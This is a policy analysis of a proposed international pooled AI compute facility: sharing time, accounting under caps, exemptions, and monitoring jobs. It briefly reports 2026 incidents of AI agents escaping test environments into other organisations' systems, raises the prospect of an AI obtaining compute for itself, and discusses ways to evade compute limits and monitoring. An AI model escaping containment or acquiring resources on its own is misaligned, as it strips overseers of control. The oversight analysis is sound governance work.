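Expert panels are the other way to keep computing time out of the voting. As a rule, independent specialists review applications for the EU's share of EuroHPC time, and public-sector users get the time free. EuroHPC's Governing Board monitors how much time goes to each country and can propose training for users who lack skills. The Board can make exceptions by writing separate rules for projects that are strategic for the EU. The EU can also demand direct access in an emergency or for its own security, a right that no individual state has.

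Unlike a population formula, a panel can judge whether a project makes sense and requests the right amount of computing time. But panels tend to favour experienced applicants, and somebody has to appoint their members. At EMBL, the Director-General consults national institutions and proposes distinguished scientists for an advisory committee. The Council then appoints them as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Under a simple weighted majority like MacAskill's, the United States could choose every member of such a panel.

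The best arrangement would probably give each state a minimum amount of computing time under the formula, to use on projects of its choice, and have a panel award the rest on merit. The panel could also reassign hours that a state did not use within a few months, so that chips did not sit idle.

### Who should approve a sensitive job?

Giving every member a veto over potentially dangerous jobs would block many of them, even if each member rarely objected. If 20 governments each objected to 2% of these jobs, independently of one another, they would block about a third of them. Some governments would also object for reasons other than safety, for instance because the applicant came from a rival country. Weighting votes by financial contribution would not solve this problem, because members that pay more are no better at recognising a dangerous biology project.

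ITER's host has a narrower veto. Europe must agree to any decision on public health, safety, licensing or environmental protection. The host of a computing facility would probably insist on something similar for fire safety, power supply and its own criminal law. The treaty would have to list those subjects, because a host that could object on general "security" grounds could block any job.

For everything else, the members could vote on the rules and leave individual cases to technical staff who, like staff at CERN, EMBL and ITER, must not take instructions from governments. Changes to the safety rules might need a double majority. A small panel would have to decide difficult applications by a fixed date and give written reasons for any refusal. Without a deadline, a government that wanted to keep a rival off the machines could keep requesting reviews.

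Releasing a finished model is different because nobody can take it back once others have copied it, so it makes sense to require broad agreement. Forethought's plan would enforce the vote technically, if the technology allows. The project would encrypt the model and give each founder part of the key, and unlocking it would take the parts held by at least two thirds of the founders. This could stop one country from releasing or taking the model on its own, but it could not force the founders to share it. Any four of the nine could keep the model locked, even if other countries had been promised the use of it.

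## How would the facility's compute count against quotas and the cap?

How a shared facility counts against a global cap depends on the kind of cap. A per-run limit applies to each training run separately, so the facility could carry out any number of permitted runs. Under an aggregate cap, every chip in the facility counts toward a fixed total, so at least one state may have to have fewer chips of its own.

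### What a pool could do under a per-run limit

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip. They assume that the chips run at half their rated speed and use an 8-bit number format, which is about twice as fast on an H100 as the 16-bit format. With 16-bit numbers, the running times below would double and the yearly totals would halve.

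At the 8-bit rate, a pool of 10,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. That is enough for some 300 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow, each taking about 28 hours. If 100 states divided the time equally, each would get about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, enough for three runs of the maximum size. One state's runs would not reduce what any other state was allowed to train.

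Many users would adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. Scher and colleagues limit this further training to 10²³ FLOP, below their limit for new models, so a state's yearly share would cover about 30 adaptations of the maximum size. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* counts compute more strictly. An adapted model's total includes all the compute used to develop the original, and a larger model's compute is also added to that of any smaller model trained on its output. Discarded trial models do not count. If negotiators combined Aguirre's method with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could legally adapt DeepSeek-R1, whose original training exceeded that limit.

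Aguirre's method measures the computing used to produce a single model, and it would give the wrong totals for national quotas. Suppose one state trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and 20 others each made a small adaptation. If all 21 accounts included the original training, they would show at least 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips had performed little more than 10²⁴. But discarded trials do occupy chips, so a quota has to include them. A treaty that capped both individual models and national totals would therefore need two sets of accounts, one by model and one by state.

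A limit on cluster size would also restrict how much of the pool could be at one site. Miotti and colleagues would permit at most about 10,000 H100s per site, so a larger pool would need at least two sites.

### Aggregate caps in published proposals

The clearest published example of an aggregate cap is "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes its main terms, under which countries would cap their total production of robots and compute, and companies would buy tradable permits at auction. Larsen and colleagues want governments to pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

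*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that under the deal production could grow fourfold a year and the United States would have a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. That cap is almost 300 times the world's present stock, and fourfold growth would be faster than the recent trend. The reviewer expects this part of the deal to be the hardest to negotiate.

An auction would do little for a country that could not afford the permits. *Redistributive Policies* similarly notes that the dividend would spread the proceeds widely among people, but a small group would still own the machines. A shared facility could offer access as well as money if it had its own permits.

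Scher and colleagues also allow for a milder aggregate cap. Their Executive Council could limit how many AI chips factories make each year, while permitting enough to replace old chips and expand modestly.

### Five accounting rules

None of these proposals settles whose quota a shared facility would use up. The comparison of rules below is original analysis with invented quotas. Suppose three states agree to a cap of 100,000 H100s, with quotas of 30,000 for A, 60,000 for B and 10,000 for C. They set up a pool of 10,000 H100s, which A hosts, B pays for and C's researchers use. The table shows how many thousand chips each state could still have outside the pool.

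| Rule | A (host) | B (payer) | C (user) | C's own chips plus the pool | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the host | 20 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Charge the contributors | 30 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Charge the users | 30 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Set-aside | 27 | 54 | 9 | 19 | 100 |
| Leave the pool outside the cap | 30 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 110 |

Counting the pool against the host's quota is the easiest rule to check. Scher and colleagues propose that every state declare the large clusters on its territory, list the chips in them and update the list at least every 90 days, so the pool would already be on the host's list. But A would lose a third of its quota for the benefit of others. It would either refuse to host or ask for something in return, such as a share of the computing time. A state with a quota below 10,000 could not host the pool. That might rule out the small neutral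 countries that would otherwise make attractive hosts, and leave the pool in one of the states that already have the most chips.

If the treaty instead counted the pool's chips against contributors' quotas, B would pay for the pool and also lose room in its quota for 10,000 chips of its own. Donors would probably give less as a result. The rule would work better if states could contribute quota and money separately, because a state that could not afford to fill its quota could then donate the unused part while a richer state bought the chips.

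Charging the pool's chips to contributors' quotas also risks counting them twice. A would list the pool because it stands on A's territory, and B would list it because B paid. Inspectors adding up the two lists would find 110,000 chips when only 100,000 existed, and the three states would have to leave 10,000 permitted chips unbuilt. A and B could just as easily each leave the pool for the other to count, and their records would then show 100,000 chips when 110,000 existed.

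The rule that may seem fairest, counting pooled chips against the quotas of the states that use them, would give C no more computing power, since it would give up 10,000 chips at home to use 10,000 elsewhere. C would benefit only if it had a quota but no money to buy chips. And if negotiators based quotas on present holdings, many countries would have a quota close to zero and could hardly use the pool at all.

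It would also be hard to decide whose quota a user's compute should count against. A company with offices in several countries could submit its jobs through whichever country had quota to spare. Two states working on the same project might both record all of its compute, while idle hours and failed jobs might go unrecorded.

Climate negotiators faced a similar choice over electricity that crosses a border. An options paper by the UN climate secretariat, UNFCCC (1996), compares two ways of assigning the emissions. The first assigns them to the state that generates the electricity. This is simple because governments already collect the fuel data, but it makes an exporter's climate target harder to meet and leaves the consuming state with no responsibility. The second assigns them to the consuming state, which needs information from the exporter, and the two governments have to agree on the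 figures. They also have to decide who accounts for electricity lost in transmission, a question much like who accounts for idle chips. Compute would be easier to trace than electricity, since a facility's software can log every job, but the user would still depend on someone else's records.

### Why a set-aside works best

With a set-aside, negotiators would reserve 10,000 chips for the pool first and divide the other 90,000 in the original proportions. A would give up 3,000 chips, B 6,000 and C 1,000. C would still have access to almost twice as many chips as under its original quota. The facility would have its own account, so inspectors would count each chip once, including idle chips. Hosting the pool or paying for it would not change any state's quota.

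Other states would give up little compute. A pool of 10,000 H100s is about 0.06% of the world's AI compute, so each state would give up about six chips in every 10,000. Even a 1% set-aside would be a modest concession. It would hold about 171,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 100 states with equal shares to each perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year.

A percentage would suit a growing cap better than a fixed number. Under Plan A, a pool that stayed at 10,000 H100s would equal 0.0002% of the American allowance in 2032.

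The set-aside would have to cover replacements too. A pool of 10,000 chips that last about four years needs roughly 2,500 new ones a year, and a limit on production could leave it with no replacements. Scher and colleagues would count broken or retired chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Under that rule, the facility would exceed its allowance whenever new chips arrived before the old ones were certified as destroyed, unless the treaty permitted a short overlap.

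An allowance permits the facility to own chips, but someone still has to buy them. If members paid for only 4,000 of the 10,000 chips allowed, the allowance for the other 6,000 would go unused, and states at their limit would ask to borrow it. If permits were tradable, the facility could rent out the unused allowance for a year at a time and buy chips with the income. The treaty would need to limit this, because managers might otherwise find it easier to collect rent than to serve researchers in poor countries.

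Leaving the pool outside the cap would let states get around their quotas. Once B had filled its quota, it could donate another 20,000 chips to the pool and arrange to use most of them itself. This is still the most tempting option, because no state would have to give anything up and a pool of 10,000 chips would hardly affect the world total. The members could prevent B's workaround by giving the pool its own ceiling. The result would then differ from a set-aside only in that national quotas would not shrink to make room for the pool.

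### International aviation and shipping fuel

In the climate regime, emissions from international aviation and shipping count toward no country's total. According to UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*, governments calculate these emissions but report them separately. The commitments that richer states made under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol therefore do not cover them. UNFCCC (2005) explains that domestic journeys do count. If two aircraft refuel at the same airport, and one flies to another city in the country while the other flies abroad, the national total includes only the emissions from the domestic flight.

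In 1996 a technical body under the climate convention set out eight options for assigning emissions from international aviation and shipping. The consultancy CE Delft recounts that one left the emissions unallocated and the other seven assigned them to countries by different criteria. The body kept five options for further work, including the unallocated one, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*. Governments could not agree on any option before Kyoto, and the protocol required the richer states to pursue reductions through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

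The Danish agency also lists questions for judging each option, including whether a state could control the emissions assigned to it, whether the data would be precise enough, and whether the method would cover everything. The same questions are useful for compute. A host can count the chips on its territory but might have no say over the jobs they run, while a user state chooses jobs but cannot control how many chips stand idle. A facility with its own set-aside controls both the jobs and the number of idle chips, and it has the records, which is another reason to prefer that rule.

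According to UNFCCC data, the reporting states' emissions from international aviation rose 48% from 1990 to 2000, while those from international shipping stayed roughly constant. This is weak evidence that exclusion causes growth, because governments also excluded shipping, and Kyoto's targets did not yet apply to any emissions in the 1990s.

The stronger evidence is how long the arrangement has lasted. The climate convention's first conference took up the question in 1995. At sessions in 2010 and 2011, the convention's technical body only noted what ICAO and IMO had reported and invited them to keep reporting. The two organizations were still sending it submissions in June 2026.

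The excluded category is also large. The emissions-tracking group Climate TRACE (2021) estimates that shipping and aviation together emitted nearly 11 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases from 2015 to 2020, which would make them the world's fifth-largest emitter. That figure appears to include domestic journeys, so the excluded part is smaller.

Emissions excluded from national totals can still be subject to rules. International aviation, for example, has an offsetting scheme called CORSIA. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2021) also argues, based on a legal analysis, that states' obligations under the 2015 Paris Agreement cover these emissions. Governments could have avoided that dispute by settling the matter in the treaty.

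Negotiators would be wise to choose an accounting rule before the facility opens, because states that had come to rely on uncounted chips would resist bringing the pool under the cap later. If negotiators exempted the pool anyway, they could at least copy the requirement to report the excluded amount, so that others would notice if it grew.

### When several states combine their shares

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and colleagues (2024), lists two separate ways for governments to allocate compute: spreading AI development across more countries and collaborating on one very large project. A pooled facility could do some of both if its members were free to combine their shares.

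Whether states would need to combine their shares depends on the per-run limit. In a pool of 10,000 H100s shared by 100 states, each state's yearly share covers three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, so if that were the limit, states would combine shares only to save time or work together. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take slightly more than three yearly shares, so four states could combine theirs and finish it in less than 12 days if they had the whole pool to themselves. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy the entire pool for more than three years.

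A joint run is simple to account for in principle. The facility would add up all the run's operations and compare the total with the per-run limit, so four partners could not claim four limits. Under an aggregate cap on use, it would count against each partner's quota only the computing hours that partner contributed. If all four recorded the full 10²⁵ operations of a run, their combined accounts would show four times as many operations as the chips had performed.

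States could also combine compute secretly. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could split a large run into smaller tasks that each stay within a limit on cluster size but together exceed the limit on training. They recommend using cluster limits only alongside measures that track or limit total compute over time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which together could do the work of one site with 100,000. They write that a government intent on cheating could easily afford to split the run this way, even if doing so raised its cost by 30%.

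Ten states could take turns training the same model, each adding 10²³ FLOP, and together add as much compute as Scher and colleagues' limit allows for a full run. Inspectors would find this easier to detect at a shared facility, where one operator schedules all the jobs, than across 20 national sites. But the operator would have to keep a running total for each model as well as for each state.

States that can combine shares might also sell them. A company that paid 50 of the 100 governments for their time would control half of the pool, and the people the guarantee was meant for would get money at best. To prevent this, the treaty could require that every state giving time to a joint run also have researchers on the project and receive a copy of the result. A blanket ban on combining shares would be worse, because small states could not train anything larger than one share allowed, while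 a state with a large quota could still train larger models at home.

### Should inference count?

A cap on chips also covers inference, even if negotiators don't intend it to, because chips used to train models can also run finished ones. Negotiators can leave inference out by capping training operations instead. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024), distinguishes limits on the operations used to train a model from limits on owning computing infrastructure.

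Scher and colleagues would leave people free to run existing models, but they concede that governments would have to control inference too if an existing model could cause a catastrophe when run, or automate much of AI research. Aguirre proposes a separate limit on inference of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about ten times what 10,000 H100s could achieve at 8-bit precision.

For a country with few AI engineers, inference might be the main use of its share. Suppose it had 100 of the pool's 10,000 H100s. One training run of 10²⁴ FLOP a year would occupy about 32 of them, so it could use the other 68 to run a medical or farming assistant all year. With a low per-run limit, the country would therefore lose little if inference counted. If the limit were much higher, using chips for inference would leave fewer for a large training run.

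Exempting inference would give developers a reason to disguise training as inference. The two already overlap, because developers often train one model on text that another generated. Aguirre counts the work of preparing such data as part of training, and a quota on training should count it too.

The facility could physically separate training from inference. Scher and colleagues point out that chips need much faster connections for training than for inference with 2025 methods. Managers could connect some of the chips with slow cables, reserve them for inference and count only the rest against a training quota. This may not work for long, because Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips. As such methods spread, slow cables would become weaker evidence that nobody was training a model,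 and inspectors would have to examine the computing jobs themselves.

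## Should the facility be allowed to train what nobody else may?

A pool that obeys the same per-run limit as everyone else can serve many users but cannot train a model larger than the limit allows. Some supporters of a cap want to exempt one international project from it. The project's members would have a stake in the world's most advanced AI, as well as any computing time they received. But the project would be building the kind of system the cap is meant to prevent.

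### The case for one exempt project

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) combines the exemption and the cap in one scheme with two limits. Nobody could train above the upper limit "except within MAGIC", the international consortium Miotti proposed with Hausenloy and Dennis. Between the limits, MAGIC or a regulator it certified would supervise developers, who would have to show in advance that their systems were safe. Nothing would change below the lower limit.

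Hausenloy and colleagues think that safety inspections of finished models, which some proposals call for, could come too late, because a system may become much more capable during training. Somebody therefore has to watch dangerous systems as they train and be able to stop them. A project without legal competitors can wait more easily than a company whose rivals give it a reason to carry on.

MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, among the largest in 2023, and look for designs that people could understand and keep within known bounds. It would try to match the abilities of existing models with a design it could prove safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. Without that proof, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

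William MacAskill wants a monopoly for a different reason. His plan, published by Forethought, would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. He accepts this because a large lead would let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI systems were rapidly improving AI. He thinks a pause of even a few months could make a great difference. The leaders of all the founding countries would have switches that could shut down the data centres.

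MacAskill's version is riskier. The project would speed up AI development at the start, but it would slow down later only if it had no close rival and its members chose to wait despite the large amount of money they could make by continuing.

Either monopoly would reduce racing only if the main competitors joined it or stopped. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues that merging the leading AI efforts into one secure and transparent project deserves more serious study. If China or the United States stayed out, the merged project would still have a rival. Believing that it would end the race requires evidence that both governments are willing to stop the largest training runs outside it, and neither has said it would.

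### Does it matter who builds it?

One reply to Miotti's draft treaty is that if nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely, a system built in an international laboratory could escape control and be as dangerous as one built by a company. Choosing the limit is also a problem. Governments will want to train somewhat above it for their own important projects if that is safe, and the international project should not do so either if nobody can tell whether it is.

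This reply is convincing for systems far beyond today's, but less so for those just above a low limit. Developers have already released models trained with four or five times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow. One supervised project could probably repeat training on that scale with little danger, but nobody could trust a hundred unsupervised projects to stop there. So it matters who does the training within some range above the limit, though nobody knows where that range ends. It also matters more if the main danger is deliberate misuse, or companies cutting corners to win, than if it is loss of control.

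MAGIC's safeguard is its rule against building any system it cannot prove safe. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence for the safer designs MAGIC would rely on. The people judging the proof would work for the organisation that wanted to build the system, and under Miotti's scheme that organisation would also police everyone else's training. A separate body would therefore need the power to stop that organisation.

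In several incidents in 2026, AI agents at leading companies got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. An exempt facility would have to contain stronger systems than these, and central control would not be enough by itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies seven safety features to reduce the risks of a project run directly by the US government.

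Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a way to avoid a race now. They argue that nobody, including an international standards body, knows how to make advanced AI act in line with human values (alignment). They mention a globally monitored project only as one of several possible conditions for lifting the halt. The others include years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

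Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks whether governments should raise a training limit once a global project exists. That condition would be easy to check, but the project's existence would be weak evidence that the danger had passed, because its managers would still have to work out when they could safely proceed. If the rules required a particular country to take part, that country could also keep the limit in force by staying out.

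Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. A computing facility could follow a similar timetable, opening under the common limit and becoming eligible for an exemption only once members had agreed on a test for granting one.

### Safety research under the common limit

Chatham House points out that no single global institution coordinates research on safer AI. A pooled facility could do some of this work without an exemption from the cap. Its researchers could train new models up to the limit and study existing ones that exceed it. In under three hours, a pool of 10,000 H100s could complete the largest adaptation that Scher and colleagues would allow, so a team could adapt an existing model in dozens of ways and compare the results.

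The proposed rules on methods might hinder safety researchers more than the limit on the size of training runs would. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers get around the cap. A researcher with a new and supposedly safer design could test it only up to that threshold unless the agreement's technical body approved the method. A shared facility would be a sensible place for the safety runs that this body could authorise.

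Researchers at such a facility could not find out how systems much more capable than today's behave. People disagree about how much this matters. Hausenloy and colleagues want to experiment on the largest models. A commenter on the announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, considers compute basically useless for the research groups they trust most and expects it to remain so for decades.

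Researchers could already test whether safety research needs an exemption from the cap. They could develop a safety method on small models, predict how well it would work on existing models a hundred times larger, and record how often they were wrong. If the predictions were reliable, an exemption would probably add little. If they often failed, the case for studying large systems directly would be stronger, but it would also be harder to believe that anyone could do it safely.

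Even a facility under the common limit could weaken the cap by publishing its research. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for making smaller, more understandable models as capable as larger ones could make the largest models much more powerful if others applied it to those models. They would vet research before sharing it, even with member states. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take 81 times as many operations today. A facility that published every improvement could speed this up, so it would need reviewers who could withhold some results.

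### Would guaranteed access hold the cap together?

Hausenloy and colleagues expect membership to be a core incentive for states that would otherwise have no influence over AI development, and note that a ban works better when more states join. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the claim that worldwide participation in Plan A would be "surprisingly easy". He expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others to bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees.

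If Friedman is right, governments will demand some form of access whether or not a treaty's first draft offers it. A guarantee would at least extend that access to countries with less leverage. An exemption for one project might have the opposite effect, because states that make essential chips or equipment could ask for exemptions of their own.

There is no direct evidence that a promise of computing time would change a government's decision to join. It would be evidence if governments that opposed a cap said how much access would make them sign, and then signed when they got it. A rise in membership after the facility opened would be weaker evidence, since some states might have joined to avoid sanctions.

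Access could also shorten breakout time, the time a state would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk for AI chips in general. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips so that people could continue using safe AI, and would rely on inspections and enforcement.

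Finke cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A host that seized a pool of 10,000 H100s would not need to build one. It could run the chips at their 8-bit rate and complete a training run ten times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, or one a hundred times the limit in about four months. Other governments would probably notice the seizure quickly, but they would have little time to stop the smaller run. The United States and China could do the same with their own chips, so the pool would add most to the risk in a country that previously had few chips.

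Remote users would not get this advantage, because researchers in Ghana who send jobs to a site abroad have no chips that their government could seize. The hardware risk therefore depends on where the chips are and how many are at each site, and hardly at all on how many countries use them. To measure that risk, negotiators would need to estimate each possible host's breakout time with and without the pool.

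Skills could spread to users as well as hosts. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research they want to restrict. A facility that trained a few hundred people a year to that level would noticeably increase the number within a decade. Most users would learn to adapt existing models for farming or medicine, which is much less worrying. Records of what trainees learned and where they later worked would show whether the facility was spreading the more dangerous skills.

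A facility exempt from the cap would be a much greater risk. Anyone who stole its best model would have a forbidden system without training anything, and scientists who went home might know how to build another. A commenter on AI Futures Project's scenario raises a similar concern about letting American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories. If someone there discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and either could use it in secret.

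Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if Plan A collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if governments had never tried it. This matters a lot to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects shortages of compute to keep progress gradual, but little to someone who thinks disaster is almost certain without a deal. A pool with 0.06% of the world's compute would add almost nothing to this danger, but an exempt project with the world's largest cluster could add a lot.

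Civilian nuclear programmes show that the concern about shared technology is reasonable. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. But one case does not show how common such misuse is. A better test would compare states that received civilian nuclear help with similar states that did not, counting how many in each group joined the non-proliferation treaty and how many sought weapons.

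Until there is evidence of this kind for compute, the safer choice is a modest pool that follows the common limit and has few host countries. It could still give states some benefit for joining, and it would add much less to the breakout risk than an exempt project would.

### Is a "CERN for AI" a distraction?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that governments should focus on binding limits instead. It proposes an international treaty banning the most dangerous developments, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its main premise is that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research.

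The author objects that "CERN for AI" can mean very different things. In Europe it usually means a new laboratory, which the author expects to stay two or three generations behind the leading companies unless those companies pause. It can also mean a safety research centre, but a centre without enforcement powers would not change what the companies do. The author would support merging the leading companies into one project during a credible pause, but thinks their chief executives have too much ego to agree.

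Miotti's scheme is close to the version the author would support, because it combines the laboratory with a cap. AI companies also show slightly more interest in cooperation than the author's description suggests. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. *Hassabis on the future of AI* quotes his answer, "I think so", and his hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. Both fall well short of agreeing to merge his company with its rivals.

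According to Scher and colleagues, the conference that established the IAEA took place in 1956, while the non-proliferation treaty dates from 1970. These dates contradict another of the post's claims, that nuclear history matches its order of events, with the agreement first and the institution second. From the start, the agency's purpose was to promote civilian nuclear technology as well as to inspect it. This history shows that an institution offering access need not prevent a later agreement on limits, though it doesn't prove that a computing facility should come before a cap.

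The objection is weakest against a pool that offers computing time in return for accepting a cap, since the offer is part of the negotiation over limits. But governments could still fund the pool, which is the popular part of the bargain, and drop the cap. Europe's campaign for a CERN for AI led to plans for new supercomputers without any international limit on training. Opening a pooled facility and then letting the talks on a cap lapse would be good evidence for the objection. Governments could guard against this by paying for a small pilot first and releasing most of the money only when the cap took effect.

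## Which jobs could the facility accept, and how could it check them?

If the pool follows the global cap on training, its staff must make sure that every user does too. They also need to catch jobs that are far below the cap but dangerous for another reason, such as training a small model that helps someone design a pathogen. They would have an advantage over inspectors at a private data centre because the facility would own the machines and could stop any job. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes the same point about cloud companies, which can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot take back a chip it has allowed to be exported.

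*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud companies should have legal duties to keep AI systems secure and to help regulators oversee developers. The checks it considers include verifying customers' identities, classifying workloads (working out what kind of job is running) and adding up the compute they use. A shared facility would have the same tasks. A cloud company can turn away a customer it has doubts about, but the facility would need better reasons to refuse, because it might owe that customer computing time under a treaty.

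### Who is asking?

Egan and Heim want the US government to make cloud companies find out who runs and owns each company they serve, as banks must before opening a company's account. Customers would provide proof of incorporation, the names of their directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The cloud company would check this against government registers. Most organisations have already given their banks this information, so collecting it should be cheap.

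Egan and Heim would check only customers who use about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, which is far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Hardly any user of the pool would reach that level, so the facility would have to set a much lower threshold or check everybody. Checking everybody is realistic if most users work for public universities and ministries that their own governments can vouch for. Staff would still have to ask who would receive the result, since a university might be running the job for a company.

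Egan and Heim also want proof that each customer is a real legal entity, so that an AI system can't obtain compute for itself. That precaution seems less far-fetched after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments.

Their warning signs of a high-risk customer would be harder to adopt. Some are about the customer's conduct, such as unclear funding or a request for far more compute than leading models need. Others are being on an American sanctions list or having strong ties to a "country of concern". An international facility could not apply one member's blacklist to another member's universities. The treaty could instead refer to UN sanctions and otherwise require the facility to judge applicants only by what they have done and what they want to do.

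### What the applicant declares

An applicant would state what the job is for, whether it involves training, which existing model it starts from and how many FLOP it needs. Staff can convert the FLOP figure into computing time. At the 8-bit rate that Scher and colleagues use, 10²² FLOP takes roughly 2,800 hours on one H100. The scheduling software could then stop the job once it had used those hours plus a small margin for restarts after a crash.

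For runs above 10²² FLOP, Scher and colleagues would require the developer to submit not just a budget but all the training code and data to the agreement's technical body before starting. The American and Chinese inspectors would check the code against the list of approved methods before approving the run. The technical body could agree in advance to small changes during training. It could also request copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

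Inspectors are the most common check in researchers' drafts of such agreements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include official approval before training, and two include customer checks at compute providers.

Reviewers would have to consider a job's subject as well as its size. Egan and Heim point out that some specialised models raise concerns about biochemical weapons even though training them did not require massive compute. The facility could therefore keep a short list of subjects, such as pathogen genomes, toxic chemicals, cyberattacks and AI research itself, and send any job on those subjects to a specialist.

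Reviewing requests need not take many people. If the facility received 5,000 requests a year and specialists spent two working days on each of the 5% that needed review, the work would take 500 working days, or two to three full-time reviewers. Reviewing every request this way would take about 45 reviewers.

### What staff can see without reading the data

While a job runs, the operator can see how many chips it uses and for how long, how they are connected, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. Cloud companies already collect such records for billing and fraud detection, without needing to open customers' files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods for monitoring and controlling compute. The table shows five that a pool could use. "Near-term" means that a method needs more engineering but no fundamental research.

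| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Chips, hours, connections and power | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if users cooperate; near-term if they may not |
| Customer checks | Who is using the chips, and their stated purpose | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is doing heavy computing | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
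| Operation counters secured inside the chip | How many FLOP the chip has performed | Needs research and development |

Customer checks get a lower rating than billing records mainly because cloud companies would have to coordinate. A single facility would need less coordination, so it could probably start checking its users straight away.

Only workload classification, in which software identifies the type of job from signals such as power use and network traffic, has a measured success rate. According to Ansari, it has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it on users who are trying to mislead it.

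Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose the facility ran 10,000 jobs a year that users had declared as inference, and ten of them were actually training. If the software misclassified 5% of the inference jobs and 5% of the training jobs, it would flag about 500 inference jobs along with nine or ten training jobs. Fewer than one flag in 50 would be a real violation. Staff should therefore question the user about a flagged job first, and stop it only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

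Power monitoring would be even less useful for judging individual jobs. Ansari found no published study of how often it misclassifies other work as AI training. Climate simulations and molecular modelling also draw a lot of power, and a facility for public researchers would probably run plenty of both.

The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the chip's control software can access them. This access matters little when the operator is checking a remote user, who does not control that software, but it matters more when other governments want to check the operator. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. He recommends aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because tamper-proof equipment is too high a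 standard.

In its first years, the facility would have to rely on people. Scher and colleagues propose using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and switching off any chips that can't be verified this way. The American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to be technically sufficient for chips in monitored buildings, because someone can always cut the power. Being able to do so would reassure other governments, but actually doing it would deny researchers the computing time their countries had been promised.

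### Checks after the job has finished

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare controls on compute to taxation, in which employers withhold tax from wages and auditors look for mistakes later. After a job, the facility's auditors could compare the applicant's declaration with the usage records. They could also repeat part of the training to see whether it gave the same result. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest permitted, would take only about 2,800 chip-hours.

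Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body test the finished model, partly to check whether the body's limits on training were still low enough. Other governments might get a summary of the results, but they would not get the model unless its owner agreed.

Checking a run by repeating part of it means handling the training data. Cryptographic proofs of training are meant to let a developer show what it trained without revealing that data. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such proofs, but Ansari counts them among the least mature methods.

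Penalties should depend on what the auditors find. Garrido-Merchán notes that in the long-lasting shared resources Ostrom studied, rule-breakers faced graduated sanctions, and the monitors were accountable to the users. A team that underestimated its FLOP budget by a tenth might get a warning, while one that lied about its purpose could lose access.

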